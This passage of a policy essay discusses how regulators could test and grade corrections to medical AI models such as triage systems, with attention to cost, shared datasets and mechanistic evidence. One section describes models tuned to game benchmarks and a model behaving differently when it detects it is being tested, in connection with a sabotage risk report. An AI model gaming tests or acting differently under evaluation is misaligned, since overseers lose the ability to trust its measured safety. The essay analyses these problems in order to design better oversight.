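Urgent repairs can't wait for all this evidence, and the scale doesn't require them to if the regulator lets makers install a promising change under a compensating control. Banks can already do something similar with a model they urgently need, though the Federal Reserve expects them to tell the people relying on it about its limitations. The regulator's permission should have an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent.

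Demanding proof could also discourage makers from improving their products. MHRA warns that AI systems may become less safe if makers can't update them efficiently. It describes a new version of a tool for examining bowel cancer slides, which performed better without any change in the tool's purpose or risk. If the rules are unclear, the maker of such a tool might resubmit everything for a limited update, or treat an important change as minor and skip the scrutiny. A published scale would help with both problems, because the maker would know before starting which tests it had to pass.

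Small firms have a stronger complaint. If three doctors each spend a minute on each of the roughly 5,000 messages needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, one test takes 250 hours of their time. A large company can easily pay for this, but a start-up might not be able to.

Sharing test cases would spread the cost. A developer in the MHRA's programme proposed a national reference dataset for AI that reads tissue slides, including borderline cases and variation between NHS laboratories. A similar collection of patients' messages would let small firms test their repairs for little more than the cost of running the model. Someone would have to pay for the collection and keep it up to date, though, and each hospital would still need to check the model on its own patients. If a firm can't afford even that, the regulator can let it sell the system only for less dangerous uses, because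 a missed emergency is just as harmful when the firm has a small budget.

A hospital or bank that bought its model can't change the weights, but it can measure the errors. The Federal Reserve tells banks to monitor vendors' models and compare their outputs with real outcomes. Regulators could reasonably require the supplier to prove the correction and the buyer to prove that its own controls work. That division doesn't work if the supplier has built its product on another company's general-purpose model. Developers told the MHRA that such models can change behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to any particular update. In that case, the supplier should have to keep using one version of that model or rerun the tests on a schedule.

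### Tests that stop working

Once makers know how a regulator tests corrections, they will tune their models to the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. She thinks talk of auditing may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. This lack of methods is a good reason not to apply the six grades to such risks yet, but a much weaker objection to using them for triage, where doctors can find out which patients had emergencies.

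Keeping the test cases secret makes it harder for a maker to tune its model to them. MHRA says that a dataset for regulatory benchmarking needs to be independent of the maker's development process, and warns that using the same dataset for both may lead to overfitting. The regulator could hold the cases itself, run the model on its own computers and tell the maker only whether the model passed. It would also have to replace some of the cases regularly, because the maker could learn a little about them from each result.

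A secret test may not be enough if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A model that only sorts messages is unlikely to behave differently under test, but a general-purpose model inside a triage system might. Mixing test messages into the hospital's ordinary traffic would make them harder to recognise.

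Tests also become less useful when models get nearly everything right. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. According to the review, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because its models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. If a regulator's test can no longer separate good corrections from bad ones, it needs harder cases. The opinions of the people who built the system would be a poor substitute.

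### When testing is impossible

Some harms are too rare to test in the ordinary way. The MHRA gives the example of Eye2Gene, which helps identify inherited eye diseases. Few people have these diseases, a patient's outcome can take years to learn, and genetic tests are often inconclusive. The maker may therefore never collect enough cases with a known right answer to show that a correction worked.

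Mechanistic evidence arguably deserves more weight when an error is rare. Suppose the triage model overlooks a dangerous combination of two drugs that appears in one message in 100,000. The maker can write 300 artificial messages about the combination and show that the repaired model catches them all, but this test can't show that the model would treat a real patient's message the same way. The test would be more convincing if engineers found that the model responds to both kinds of message through the same internal features, and that blocking those features made it miss the combination in both. Karvonen and Marks's work on hiring bias gives some hope that such repairs can carry over to real cases, since they found their repair using artificial examples and it also worked on real CVs.

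Mechanistic evidence can be wrong, and it is hardest to check in the cases where a regulator would most like to rely on it. The regulator could ask the maker to show first that its method works on more common errors. For instance, before running the model on 200 new messages, the engineers could predict from its internal activity which ones it would miss. An independent tester could also plant a fault in a copy of the model and see whether the engineers find it.

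Even a method that passed those checks would deserve less trust here than in a case like hiring bias, because making a model use information it neglects is harder than stopping it from using information. A regulator could let the hospital use the repaired model on the strength of the mechanistic evidence, but it should record that nobody has tested the correction on real cases and require the hospital to keep a pharmacist or a separate drug-interaction checker in place.
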